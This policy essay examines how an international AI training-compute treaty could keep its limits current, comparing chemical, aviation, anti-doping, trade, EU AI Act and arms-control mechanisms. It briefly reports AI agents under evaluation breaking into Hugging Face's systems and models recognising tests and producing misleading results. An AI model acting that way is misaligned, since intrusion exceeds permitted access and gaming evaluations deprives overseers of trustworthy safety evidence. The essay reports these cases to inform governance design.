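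Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes lung cancer and other diseases. The committee found that it met the criteria for listing, and in 2006 the conference agreed but did not list it because several governments objected. Objections have blocked the listing at every conference since.

The objectors have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada and Ukraine (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada dropped its opposition the next year, after its last asbestos mines had stopped work. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* names Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria as the objectors in 2017. *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, lists six objectors in 2023, including Pakistan but no longer Syria.

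The most recent attempt was on 7 May 2025, when six parties again opposed the listing. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda for its next meeting, due in 2027, by which time the listing will have been pending for 21 years.

Supporters have tried to change the rule instead. The campaign magazine Hazards reports that opponents blocked a 2017 proposal to let three-quarters of the parties list a chemical. In 2023 other governments proposed a new annex for blocked chemicals, which would bind only the states that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2025 Kazakhstan, by contrast, proposed that the conference drop any item it had failed to settle after three ordinary meetings, which would have rewarded governments for blocking. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

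Some governments object on economic grounds, saying that buyers and certification bodies treat a listing as if it were a ban, although observers at the 2025 conference doubted this. The experts' task was to say whether chrysotile met the criteria, not to assess the consequences of listing it, so better evidence would not have changed the result.

In 2025 governments agreed under the Stockholm Convention to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos. A few days later, at the same venue, they could not agree under the Rotterdam Convention even to exchange information about it when it was traded. Rotterdam listings require consensus, whereas the Stockholm parties can vote if consensus fails. They can also opt out of a listing. The exemptions in the Stockholm listing probably helped too.

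| Experts | What happens to their advice | Can one state block the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels | Parties must assess the controls at least every four years and may then adjust them | No |
| Stockholm review committee | The conference must decide on a listing, but has no deadline | No |
| WHO drug committee | The Commission accepts or rejects it, with no deadline | No |
| Rotterdam review committee | The conference must decide on a listing, but has no deadline | Yes |

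### The expert panels on AI

Two international groups of experts already assess AI. The newer one is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

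The panel's job is to summarise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when it sees a need. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other groups. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027. The preliminary report describes an "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but they may get it too late to act on it.

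The panel can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's brief on the incident. The brief found that the problem for governments was shifting from AI models to AI agents, which can act on their own. This finding might lead parties to revise a treaty written around training runs. A second brief, on how countries can build the skills to benefit from AI, followed in November.

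The older group writes the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. The first edition came out in January 2025, an update followed that October, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

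Neither group can trigger a legal change. Governments have no duty to respond to the groups' findings or vote on them, and no treaty sets limits on AI that the findings could alter. The closest link to a decision is the talks planned for 2027, in which governments will try to agree on priorities for AI governance, taking account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues. At a later review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue on its present terms.

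An AI treaty could still use the UN panel without changing its mandate. An estimate of g is a factual finding rather than a recommendation, so the panel could publish one every year and the treaty could specify what the parties must do with it. The mandate's exclusion of military AI would be a bigger obstacle, because a training limit that ignored military models would leave a large gap.

### Who appoints the experts, and who gives them data?

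Governments are more likely to trust experts they helped to choose, but giving them a say also lets them obstruct the selection. At the 2025 chemicals conferences, two parties blocked the eastern European nominations, and the region's seats on the expert committees went unfilled. The UN panel avoids this by having the Secretary-General propose a complete list, but the Inquirer reports that the United States complained about a "nontransparent" selection and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies.

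The limit on members from one country may add to the difficulty. According to the panel's own report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Each has two of the panel's 40 members. That is sensible for a scientific body meant to serve every country, but a treaty would require the most from the two governments with the fewest seats relative to what they would give up. They might accept the experts' findings more readily if they had more say in the body that acts on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

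Experts also need data, and the UN panel has no right to demand any. Relying on what an industry volunteers is risky, as the Stockholm committee learned with UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. An airline industry association assured the committee that manufacturers were already moving to alternatives for certain tapes and adhesives. In 2023 the parties agreed to eliminate UV-328, and it was then found in nearly 4,000 aircraft. In 2025 they reopened the listing to add an exemption, which they had never done before.

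That seems to have been an honest mistake, but AI companies would have a motive to mislead, because a high estimate of g would lower their training limit. They also have most of the relevant data, including how much compute their unreleased models took to train. A treaty could require them to report it confidentially and let inspectors check samples against the original records. The experts would not need enforcement powers to do this, just as IAEA inspectors examine nuclear sites but leave sanctions to the UN Security Council.

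### Should advice force a vote?

Under the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions, the conference "shall decide" on a recommended chemical. Neither convention sets a deadline, which makes the duty weak, as the chrysotile case shows. An AI treaty could require a vote within 60 days of a recommendation, online if necessary. It would also have to specify what happens if the parties miss the deadline or the vote is inconclusive, to avoid a dispute like the one over Russia's Novichok proposal.

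The strongest version would put the experts' recommendation into effect unless a majority voted against it. A government that wanted to keep the old limit would then have to persuade a majority, because delay alone would not block the change. Leading AI powers may well refuse such a rule for large cuts to the limit, but they might accept it for cuts that only offset improvements in algorithms.

Proposals differ on how often the experts should report. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one draft treaty whose parties would review the threshold at least once a year, and cites other researchers who suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. At g = 3, a limit loosens by about 20% in two months. Annual reports would probably be enough if each one recommended a schedule of monthly cuts for the coming year.

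### Could a limit change automatically?

Parties can avoid negotiating each change from scratch by agreeing on a formula in advance. The commission that manages southern bluefin tuna has done this since 2011, setting its total catch limit with a formula that uses scientific data on the stock. The formula can change the limit by no more than 3,000 tonnes at a time. Members still formally adopt each limit and can depart from the formula in exceptional circumstances.

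An AI treaty could divide its training limit each year by the latest estimate of g. If the limit began at 10^24 FLOP and the estimates were 2.5 in the first year and 3.5 in the second, it would fall to 4 × 10^23 and then to about 1.1 × 10^23. The treaty would have to specify the estimation method in advance, or the parties would argue about it whenever they disliked an estimate. It could also take the median of estimates from several independent teams, so that no single team controlled the result.

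Tests of dangerous capabilities would make a less reliable trigger. Scholefield and colleagues cite one researcher, Righetti, who thinks a low score means a model is probably safe in that respect, but a high score does not necessarily mean it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A high score could therefore trigger an automatic cut that is not needed. The UN panel warns that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which makes low scores less reassuring too.

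A serious incident is easier to identify than a capability, but it does not show what the new limit should be. The Hugging Face breach involved agents under evaluation, which a lower limit on future training would not have stopped. An incident would work better as a trigger for an emergency meeting, perhaps with a temporary halt to the kind of activity involved. Companies might then try to hide incidents, so the treaty would need penalties for failing to report them.

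### Are the experts making political choices?

Some critics object that no panel can confine itself to facts. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train AI systems, and that this apparently neutral wording is political. If a definition can shift attention away from developers, an estimate that lowers their training limit is bound to be controversial.

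The parties can reduce the problem by choosing the acceptable level of risk themselves. They might decide, for example, that nobody may train a model more capable than a named existing one. The experts would then work out how much compute it would take to train a model that capable with current algorithms. They would still have to judge whether two models were equally capable, but the parties would have decided how capable a model may be.

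Setting the limit is still partly a political decision, because estimates of g vary so widely that the experts could easily make it much too loose or much too strict. Scientific evidence cannot settle which mistake is worse, so the treaty should specify which end of the range the experts should favour.

The treaty should also say who bears the burden of proof. Righetti recommends tests convincing enough to persuade governments that a model is dangerous, which leaves the burden with governments. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who would make developers show that a model is safe. Since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, even a careful developer might be unable to meet that standard, and the rule could amount to a ban. Governments should choose between these approaches openly when they negotiate the treaty, because otherwise the experts will have to choose for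 them the first time the evidence is unclear.

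## Can a treaty leave its technical details to another body?

A treaty can give outside experts more than an advisory role by relying on rules they write to define a duty, which is called delegated standard-setting. For example, an AI treaty might require companies to protect their models according to a named security standard. Whether the duty changes when the experts revise the standard depends on how the treaty refers to it.

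### Fixed and changing references

A treaty can adopt a standard as it stood on one date (a fixed reference) or together with any later revisions (a changing reference). Only a changing reference keeps the treaty current without a decision by the parties. Under a fixed reference, a new edition has no effect until the parties accept it, just as if they had copied the old one into an annex.

The drawback of a changing reference is that the parties lose control. Suppose an AI treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP and leaves the counting method to a standard that treats all operations equally. Two years later, the body that maintains the standard decides to count an operation on 8-bit numbers as half an operation on 16-bit numbers, because it is less precise and chips perform it about twice as fast. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations, which was illegal before the change, now counts as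 7.5 × 10^23 and is legal, although no government voted to loosen the limit.

Some national constitutions limit how far a parliament can agree in advance to future rules. Treaties on aviation, doping and trade have dealt in different ways with states' loss of control over rules that another body sets.

### Aviation: standards with a right to differ

The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation leaves most technical rules to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a body of 36 elected states. The Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote and publishes them as annexes. A new standard takes effect three months after the Council sends it to ICAO's 193 member states, or later if the Council chooses, unless a majority of them (at least 97) disapprove.

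A state that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard doesn't need permission to depart from it, but must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. This freedom makes it easier for the other members to let 36 governments write the rules. But many states fail to report their differences, so airlines and regulators cannot always tell which rules a country follows. States also have no right to differ over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone.

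ICAO's procedure is quick only once a standard is ready. A proposal takes about two years on average to be adopted. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council did not adopt a standard on tracking airliners at least every 15 minutes over the oceans until November 2015, and the standard applied only from November 2018.

States mostly comply with ICAO standards because their airlines want to fly abroad. In May 2021 the United States found that Mexico did not meet the standards and downgraded its safety rating. Mexican airlines could not add US routes until September 2023.

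*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that borrows from this model. The organization would certify countries instead of companies, and national regulators would apply its minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. These measures would penalize departures from a standard, which a right to file differences does not do on its own. The threat would be least effective against the United States, because other countries would have to give up American AI to carry it out.

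### Anti-doping: a list that governments can reject

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a foundation under Swiss law, writes the code that sports organisations follow and the list of drugs and methods that athletes may not use. UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005) connects governments to these documents in several ways.

UNESCO's anti-doping convention refers to a fixed version of the World Anti-Doping Code, the one that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) adopted on 5 March 2003. The parties commit themselves only to the code's principles. WADA has since rewritten the code several times. The convention also reproduces the latest versions of WADA's standards for laboratories and testing, but only for information, so WADA can change them without creating any new legal duty.

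The Prohibited List is a binding annex and has a special amendment procedure. When WADA informs UNESCO of a new list, UNESCO notifies the parties, and the change passes unless two-thirds of them object within 45 days. UNESCO then sends a second notice, and the new list takes effect 45 days later for every party that has not refused it. With 150 parties, 100 would have to object to block a change, compared with 51 under SOLAS.

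The procedure can take about three months, during which a training limit would loosen by roughly 30% at g = 3. Amending the convention's main text takes much longer. Half the parties must support a proposal before the conference considers it, and two-thirds must later ratify it.

This procedure is close to a changing reference, but the two lists can still differ for a while. WADA's 2026 list applied to athletes from 1 January. On 9 February, the Dutch government's online edition of UNESCO's convention still gave the 2025 list as the annex in force, with changes pending, though the website may have been slow to update. The difference does little harm in sport, because sports organisations suspend athletes under WADA's own rules whatever the annex contains. The standards body's rules would not bind AI companies in this way unless the companies had separately agreed to obey it.

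Drafters can also word the list's entries so that they last longer. The list bans any drug that no health authority has approved for human use, even if no other entry covers it. The entry on anabolic steroids includes substances with a similar structure or effect, so a chemist can't avoid the ban by slightly altering a molecule. A list of restricted AI training methods could include the same kind of clause, although developers would complain, with some reason, that they could not know in advance what counted as similar.

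Governments give up less in this convention than the two-thirds rule suggests. A new entry mainly affects athletes, and many of the states' own duties apply only "where appropriate". Public authorities also pay half of WADA's core budget, which gives them influence outside the formal procedure. The United States, for example, withheld its 2024 contribution after a dispute over WADA's handling of positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. A limit on AI training would burden some governments far more than a ban on another steroid does, and they would be less willing to accept one that 99 of 150 parties opposed.

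### Trade law: standards as a starting point

Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a member that regulates a product must use the relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. The agreement presumes that rules that follow these standards do not restrict trade unnecessarily. A parallel agreement on food safety names the bodies whose standards count, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up to write food standards.

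A dispute between the European Union and Peru over tinned fish shows how far these duties reach. In 1989 the EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. A Codex standard, which the commission revised in 1995, let other species use the name with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". The EU argued that its rule was older than the WTO duty and that only standards adopted by consensus should count. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2002, and the EU changed its rule.

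Governments fought harder over Codex standards once the standards could determine the outcome of trade disputes. In 1995 the commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. In 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes farm animals leaner, by 69 to 67. The EU opposed both and kept its bans. An AI standards body could become just as divided once its counting method determined which models were legal.

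The WTO also considers who may take part in setting a standard. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, its Appellate Body refused to treat one group's rules as an international standard because new states could join the group only by invitation. A standard written by a few AI companies, or by a closed group of governments, would probably fail the same test.

Trade law gives governments a lot of room to disagree, which suits food labels better than a limit on AI training. A government that departed from the limit would defend itself before a tribunal, possibly for years, while its developers kept training models. The WTO's Appellate Body has also had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019.

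### The EU's power to move an AI threshold

Several governments have tried to delegate changes to an AI threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave the task to the Secretary of Commerce, and that California's SB 1047 would have given it to a state agency. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, still has a similar provision.

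Article 51 of the Act concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model trained with less compute in the category because of its capabilities. An outdated compute threshold therefore does less damage than it would in a treaty with no other test.

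Changing the Act normally requires new legislation, but the Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act after consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council of national ministers then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

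The Commission appears never to have used this power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

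*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the EU's power as an example of how regulators could quickly revise thresholds. The legal procedure is quick, but somebody has to start it. Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a duty to update the threshold when necessary. The Act sets no deadline for updating it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act provides no formula for doing so.

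The threshold could also reasonably move in either direction, depending on its purpose. The European Commission describes that purpose as singling out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold if leading developers use more compute each year. If the purpose is instead to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a developer using 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 could match a model that would have needed about 1.3 × 10^26 when the Act took effect. Legislators therefore have to decide which purpose the threshold serves, and experts can then calculate it.

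The Commission's inaction may have been fortunate, because industry lobbyists had asked for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it.

A treaty could use the Act's procedure and add regular reviews of the compute threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes such reviews, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. After each review, the treaty's council could propose a new limit, which would take effect unless the conference of the parties objected within three months.

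### What happens when the standards are late?

The AI Act relies on outside standards as well as delegated acts. A harmonised standard is one the EU has requested and then listed in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The company can comply in other ways, but then has to show that its method is good enough.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline that August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest are still in development.

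Because of the delay, the EU changed the law in 2026, postponing its rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had originally proposed that the rules start once it confirmed that enough standards and other support were available, and no later than these dates.

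An AI treaty whose duties took effect only once a standard was ready would be open to the same delay. Companies employ many of the people who write technical standards, and some of those companies would benefit from a slow committee. The treaty could instead apply a crude rule from the first day until the parties had a better standard. For example, it could count every operation used in training at full value. Developers who found the crude rule unfair would have a reason to finish the standard quickly.

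The EU has no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months, two months late. Following the code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. But the experts, a small appointed group who could consult widely and then decide, finished much sooner than standards committees that had to reach consensus.

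### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

Delegation is attractive because few diplomats know how to count 8-bit operations or protect a data centre from hackers. Engineers who work on these problems can also correct a small error without waiting for an annual conference. But many of the people who know most about these problems work for the companies that the treaty would restrict.

Giving countries equal votes does not remove this advantage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each national member one vote, but volunteers do most of the drafting, and their employers usually pay for their time. A large AI company can send people to every meeting, while a small country or a charity may struggle to send anyone. A treaty could pay for experts from poorer countries and limit the number from any one company, as the UN's AI panel does. These measures would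 reduce the companies' advantage in votes and arguments more than the advantage they get from their private data.

The parties could also let a revision take effect automatically if it made the counting method stricter or clearer, but require their approval for one that made a previously illegal training run legal, like the 8-bit revision. They would have to decide who classified each revision. A stricter method could also do harm if it went further than the parties intended.

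Another problem is that ISO charges for most of its standards. A copy of its main standard on managing AI costs about 200 Swiss francs, which is trivial for a company but a nuisance for a journalist or citizen who wants to know what the law requires. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to four harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. A treaty could limit its references to standards that are free to read, though its parties might then have to replace the income that standards bodies lose.

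The need for consensus also slows these bodies. ISO standards often take about three years to develop. Over that time, a training limit would loosen by a factor of 27 if g = 3. These bodies are better suited to standardizing methods that change slowly, such as how to record a training run, than to setting the limit itself.

### What could an AI treaty cite today?

| Matter | What exists | Could a treaty cite it? |
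|---|---|---|
| How a company manages AI risks | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Yes, but a company can follow it and still train a dangerous model |
| Ordinary information security | ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes, as a minimum |
| Securing model weights against the strongest attackers | Security levels proposed by RAND (2024) | As guidance only |
| Counting training FLOP | EU rules and established estimation methods | Nearly |
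| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Many tests but no accepted standard | No |

Counting FLOP is the AI-specific matter closest to ready. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which covers much of what a narrower definition would miss. *Training compute thresholds* describes two ways to estimate FLOP, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's size, and calls for standardised methods.

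The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, then adjusts the result because chips rarely run at full speed. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold. At 35% they perform about 9.1 × 10^24, just below it. A standard would have to specify how developers measure that percentage.

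The other method is a rule of thumb that counts six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, counting all of them would give a result 15 times too high. The rule also leaves out the text a model generates for itself during reinforcement learning, so a standard would need a separate rule for that.

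A common method would still depend on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing rules rely on developers to report their own compute. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders calling for the EU to build the capacity to check such claims.

Chips are easier to compare, because manufacturers publish their speeds and US export rules have used a formula for processing performance since 2023. A treaty could copy that formula. It should not refer to the US rules as amended over time, because that would let the United States change every other party's obligations by changing its own regulations.

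Standards for securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are less developed. General security standards cover passwords, access rights and staff procedures, but a company could meet them and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand, but called its lists of protective measures preliminary. Inspectors would need agreed tests before they could certify that a company had reached a level, and publishing too much detail about those tests could help attackers.

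Tests for dangerous capabilities are the least suitable for a fixed reference. Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score, and the UK's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report. A treaty could name a body to choose the tests and replace them when they stop working. That body would need the power to keep some tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

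## Do review conferences and expiry dates keep security treaties current?

Governments seldom let a standards body decide how many weapons they may keep. Security treaties rely more on fixed dates when the parties must revisit the whole agreement. At a review conference, the parties examine how the treaty is working. A sunset clause ends the treaty, or one of its duties, on a set date unless the parties renew it.

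A review conference can assess whether the parties have kept their promises, agree on what the text means and recommend new steps. It seldom changes the text, because that would take a formal amendment. It usually tries to adopt a final document by consensus. This document binds the parties politically but not legally, so a government that ignores it may face criticism but has not broken the treaty.

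### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 25-year deadline

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It forbids most of them to acquire nuclear weapons. The five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must negotiate towards disarmament.

The parties have never amended the NPT, and UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* helps explain why. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. The same states must then ratify it, and it binds only the parties that do. Reviews are much easier to arrange. The treaty required one after five years and lets a majority of the parties call more at five-year intervals.

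The NPT also set a deadline for deciding how long it would last. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date, but Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever. The final text therefore called for a conference after 25 years, which could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods but could not let it lapse. A majority of the parties could decide, and no government would have to ratify the result.

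The official record of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) lists three proposals. Canada's proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely had 111 sponsors, well over half of the 178 parties. Indonesia and 13 other states wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time, and Mexico made the third proposal.

Canada and the other states that favored indefinite extension could have won a vote but wanted consensus, which gave the doubters some bargaining power. Many developing countries feared that an indefinite treaty would let the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever (Kimball and Rydell 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Indonesia and South Africa asked for stronger reviews and a set of disarmament goals in return for making the treaty permanent. Arab states obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament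 group, the conference's president avoided a vote by getting everyone to agree that a majority supported indefinite extension. Many have since argued that the extension was conditional on the promises made alongside it.

Under the NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Strengthening the review process for the Treaty* (1995), the parties would hold a preparatory meeting, normally lasting ten working days, in each of the three years before a review conference. Review conferences would "look forward as well as back".

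The deadline produced some results. Negotiators finished the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, as the 1995 conference had asked, though it is still not in force. States agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament at the 2000 review and, after a failure in 2005, on 22 actions at the 2010 review. But the nuclear-weapon states already had their permanent treaty, so the other states could no longer threaten to withhold an extension if these promises were not kept.

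### Three failed reviews

No NPT review conference has agreed on a substantive outcome since 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

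The next review met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to try to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what he removed or weakened, including criticism of the expansion of nuclear arsenals and a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons.

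The one remaining disputed sentence stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May Viet announced there was no consensus and did not put the draft to the conference.

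None of these disputes was mainly about whether the NPT's rules had gone out of date. But because the parties adopt a single document by consensus, a disagreement over one paragraph can block the whole document. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China did not, and the proposal failed. The Netherlands and other states had suggested holding the next review in 2030, but that proposal also failed. The next review will take place in 2031, 21 years after the parties last agreed on an outcome.

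After the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the treaty's legal duties had not changed. Some observers had argued beforehand that a final document was unnecessary for this reason. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls this argument "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its parties' continued political support.

Such a gap would undermine an AI treaty even if its political support held up. The NPT's main ban means much the same as it did in 1970, because what counts as a nuclear weapon has hardly changed. But at g = 3, a training limit left unchanged for 21 years would loosen by a factor of about ten billion.

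### What the Biological Weapons Convention's reviews added

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties. It bans all biological agents and toxins that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, so it doesn't depend on a list of banned agents. In 2011, the Seventh BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that the ban applies to all relevant scientific developments. The ban would therefore cover a virus designed with AI for use as a weapon, without any amendment.

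However, the convention has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001.

Review conferences have filled part of the gap. The convention required only one, but the parties have kept holding them, usually every five years. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine factories. In 2006 they created a small support unit, which now has four staff posts. They did this without amending the convention or waiting for governments to ratify anything.

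These reports are called confidence-building measures. They are politically binding, a category that UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) distinguishes from the convention's legally binding duties and its purely voluntary ones. For decades most parties did not submit the reports, but participation has improved a lot recently. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 parties had reported that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

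Daniel Feakes, the unit's head, told delegates in August 2025 that the number of parties that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, helped by the unit's training (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He also said that only 67 parties had met the 2025 deadline and that about 65% of that year's reports were closed to the public.

Few governments seem to read the reports. The unit surveyed about 60 officials at a workshop in 2024, and 59% hardly ever or never looked at other countries' reports. Only 7% did so regularly. Feakes also warned that the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, notes doubts about how complete and accurate they are.

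The forms are also out of date. The parties last changed them substantially in 1991 and made minor changes in 2011. A review conference can add a politically binding measure quickly, but if it works by consensus, updating the measure later also requires consensus.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, with 60 days of substantive talks over four years. In August 2026 the group's members provisionally agreed that a proposed science group should report every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had by then agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, though Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The final session is due to begin on 7 December. The chair warned that some of the working group's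 proposals may have to wait until 2032 if the next review conference, in 2027, only starts a further process instead of acting on them.

More frequent meetings do not necessarily help. The convention's parties also meet every year, and in December 2025 Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how the parties had planned to meet for three days but finished on the first day, after dealing only with procedure.

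### How New START changed between deadlines

A treaty with only two parties is easier to update. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. A long protocol contained the detailed rules for exchanging data, conducting inspections and converting weapons.

Amendments to New START ordinarily needed ratification, but a Bilateral Consultative Commission of American and Russian officials could agree on changes to the protocol without it if they did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". For example, the commission could adjust an inspection procedure but not lower the warhead limit. Both sides had to agree, so neither could use a technical change to impose a new duty on the other.

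Either side could also ask the commission to consider a new kind of strategic weapon, which helped with technologies the negotiators had not listed. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider that carries a nuclear warhead, is launched on a type of missile the treaty already covered. Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019, before deploying it.

A similar commission could work well for an AI agreement between the United States and China. It could change how inspectors sample a data centre's records or add a new chip to a table of processing speeds. It could not lower a training limit unless the treaty expressly gave it that power, because a lower limit affects substantive rights.

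This arrangement is weak because either side can stop it by staying away. The commission last met in October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could check the other as the treaty provided.

### The extension in 2021 and the expiry in 2026

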